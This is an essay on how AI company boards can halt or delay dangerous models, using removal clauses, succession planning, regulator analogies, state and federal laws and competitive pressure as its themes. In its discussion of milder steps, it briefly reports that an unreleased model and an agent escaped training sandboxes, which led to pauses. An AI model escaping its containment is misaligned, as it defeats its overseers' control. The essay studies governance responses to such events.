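| Step | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require more tests | Nothing yet | Executives may choose easy tests |
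| Delay release for a set number of weeks | Public use | The company can keep using the model internally |
| Limit who may use the model | Most misuse by outsiders | Trusted users can still cause accidents |
| Pause training or internal use | Further gains in ability | Expensive chips may stand idle |
| Cancel the model | All work on it | Staff and investors lose the most |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Nothing directly | Staff may leave, and the successor may release the model anyway |

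The last row helps explain what went wrong in 2023. Dismissing a chief executive is a judgment on a person and doesn't by itself stop the development of any model. A four-week delay does staff little harm and gives directors time to gather evidence before deciding on a more drastic step.

OpenAI used several of the milder steps in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds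 off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These steps show that a leading company can pause development and then continue, at least when its executives agree.

A nervous board may also use milder steps to avoid canceling anything, ordering test after test, and executives may wait out a delay. One safeguard is a rule that a failed test pauses the model until the committee votes to resume. A divided committee would then leave the model paused, whereas under an ordinary voting rule it would let the model go ahead. But a stubborn minority could also hold up a safe model.

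### Successors and new directors

A board that may need to dismiss a chief executive should know who would take over and whether senior researchers would work for that person. OpenAI's board chose Mira Murati, who held the job for three days. Such neglect is common, as few of the nonprofits in Stewart's interviews had a succession plan. Directors could review two candidates every year so that asking about them would not suggest a plan to remove the chief executive.

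A succession plan also has risks. A chief executive may push out an obvious successor. The successor may also be the board's main source of complaints about the chief executive, as Murati was, and would gain from a dismissal. Directors therefore need evidence from people who don't expect a promotion.

Vacancies can affect control of a board as much as appointments do. OpenAI's directors could act in 2023 only because several seats were empty. Anthropic's Trust lost its board majority in 2026 by leaving a seat empty. A deadline for filling seats would help. For example, if the usual body did not fill a seat within 60 days, someone else would.

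The remaining choice is who appoints directors in ordinary times. A self-perpetuating board can keep to one reading of its mission, but nobody corrects it if the reading is bad. If investors appointed the directors, they would correct the board, but in favor of profit. An outside institution could also make the appointments, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the Carlsberg Foundation. A scientific academy could judge whether a candidate understands AI, but it might take little interest in the job, and an AI company could try to win its favor with research grants. Letting an academy fill some seats and the board fill the others would limit the harm from either one's mistakes.

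### A removal clause

Fried and Reiter accept that a removal clause, which limits the harm that mission guardians can do to investors, also limits the guardians' ability to carry out the mission. They predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. In a footnote, they add that they do not know whether it is good for society that OpenAI has such guardians.

If shareholders can use the clause the day after a halt, directors will hesitate to order one. A company could suspend the clause for six months after any halt to give directors time to present their evidence. But directors who expected to lose their seats could then order a halt to keep them, so the suspension should apply only if an outside referee agrees that the halt has a serious safety reason.

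Suppose, as an invented example, that a company develops 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A board that nobody can remove votes to halt 8 of the 10, but only 30 percent of its halts survive pressure from staff and investors. A removable board votes to halt only 4, but 90 percent of its halts survive, partly because it acts only when investors are likely to agree. The unremovable board also votes to halt 15 percent of the 90 safe models by mistake, compared with 2 percent for the removable board. The last column of the table shows the results for the unremovable board if protecting staff pay raises the share of its halts that survive to 70 percent.

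| | Unremovable | Removable | Unremovable, with protected staff pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to halt dangerous models | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Halts that survive | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Dangerous models stopped | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Votes to halt safe models | 13.5 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| Safe models stopped | 4.1 | 1.6 | 9.5 |

Without protected pay, the removable board stops more of the dangerous models and fewer of the safe ones, even though it is half as willing to act. The unremovable board stops more of the dangerous models only if more than 45 percent of its halts remain in force, since 8 × 0.45 = 3.6.

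With protected pay, the unremovable board stops two more dangerous models than the removable one, and about eight more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least four times as bad as stopping a safe one, which is easily true if "dangerous" means a risk to millions of lives, but not if it means a tendency to give bad advice. If technical staff cut the share of safe models the board misjudges from 15 percent to 5 percent, the unremovable board would stop about 3.2 safe models, only 1.5 more than the removable board. Milder powers would help too, because mistakenly delaying a model for four weeks does much less harm than mistakenly cancelling it.

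The unremovable board would also look far less stable. It votes for 21.5 halts per 100 models and, without protected pay, loses about 15 of those fights. The removable board votes for 5.8 and loses fewer than one. With protected pay, the unremovable board stops more of the dangerous models, even though its more frequent fights would lead a newspaper reader to conclude that boards without accountability to investors are chaotic.

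These percentages are guesses. Real halts would not all have the same chance of survival, because staff are more likely to accept a halt when the evidence for it is good. A board that has lost several fights may also find the next one harder to win.

### People who can stop things by law

Medicine and nuclear power rely on people without a financial stake to stop profitable work. In a large drug trial, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results at set intervals. It can see which patients are getting the drug, while the company and the doctors treating them usually cannot. The members agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be for them to recommend stopping.

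A monitoring committee advises the company and usually has no legal power to stop a trial itself. But the FDA can order a trial to stop, and the company needs its approval to sell the drug. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 among the other patients. Pfizer abandoned the drug that weekend, although it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

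The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a shutdown directly. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Ethics rules bar commissioners from owning shares in the companies they regulate. The commission also keeps its own inspectors at every plant, so it doesn't have to rely on the owner's reports.

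These regulators don't need a financial stake because they can stop work without the cooperation of the people doing it. If every operator at Peach Bottom had threatened to quit in protest, the plant would still have closed. The staff could not have moved to a rival and run the same reactor without a license, and a drug company's researchers would still be subject to FDA rules if they moved to another employer in the United States. OpenAI's board had no such advantage in 2023, when Microsoft offered its employees a place to continue the same work.

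A monitoring committee also answers a narrower question. It compares deaths in two groups, while directors of an AI company may have to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere. Professional reputation can reward a good answer to a narrow question without anyone having to decide what would benefit humanity. Regulators without a financial stake do make mistakes, and critics often accuse them of excessive caution, since the public blames them for accidents but seldom for delaying a useful drug or power plant. Giving them shares in the companies they regulate would counter that caution but create a worse bias toward approval.

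### What outside enforcement adds

An AI company's board could gain some of this strength if someone outside the company could enforce its decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can already go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms they agreed in 2025. That makes it harder for executives to ignore a safety committee, but a court case takes longer than a product launch, and the officials depend on OpenAI for information.

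Anthropic is not a charity, and its Trust relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. According to *Amoral Drift*, the company and some groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allowed an unsafe and profitable plan. Delaware also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation over its stated purpose if they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so a few worried investors could bring a case. They would probably lose, because courts leave the balance between profit and mission largely to the directors.

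State laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, mainly help by requiring developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports. A director who wants a halt can point to a published promise that a release would break, and a researcher can warn officials with less fear of being fired. But beyond disclosure, these laws rely mainly on fines, and a fine of around $1 million is trivial for companies this size.

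Three federal proposals would go further by each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much as the FDA must approve a drug. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, like the inspectors at nuclear plants. None of the three is law, but if one passed, a halt would not depend on whether the staff stayed loyal to the board, and a cautious company would know that its American rivals faced the same rules. A regulator could be slow, mistaken or open to political pressure, so it would still be useful for a company's own board to be able to act first.

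### If rivals keep going

Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunities the careful ones give up. This objection applies to any halt, no matter how well the board is designed.

The effect of a halt on the overall risk depends on which company stops. Suppose three companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or 9.8 percent. The halt would still reduce the overall risk unless the two remaining companies became so careless that each one's risk rose to 7.4 percent.

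Suppose the company that stops was the careful one, with a risk of only 1 percent. The halt would be useless if each rival's risk rose from 5 to just 5.5 percent, which could easily happen if they hired its staff or hurried to win its customers. People at Anthropic who think a careful company should stay at the front rely on a version of this argument. The argument is weaker when the company has found a specific defect in its own model, because that model's risk is then no longer 1 percent. A company may also overestimate how careful it is, because its executives have a strong incentive to believe it is safer than its rivals.

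A short halt also helps rivals less than a long one. A company that stops for six weeks to fix a defect may lose some sales, while one that gives up a whole line of research could lose its position. Many of the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing development seem to have had this in mind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that those he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies want to be able to slow down at some point, with support from a third party.

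On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and that each company show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI argues that careful companies would fall behind without such an agreement, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so OpenAI wants companies to keep competing up to each limit.

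Without an enforcer, each company would have to trust the others, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could raise antitrust problems unless a government approved it. A board acting alone can still make others more likely to follow by publishing the evidence behind a halt. Rivals could then test their own models for the same fault, and regulators would have a reason to ask whether they did.
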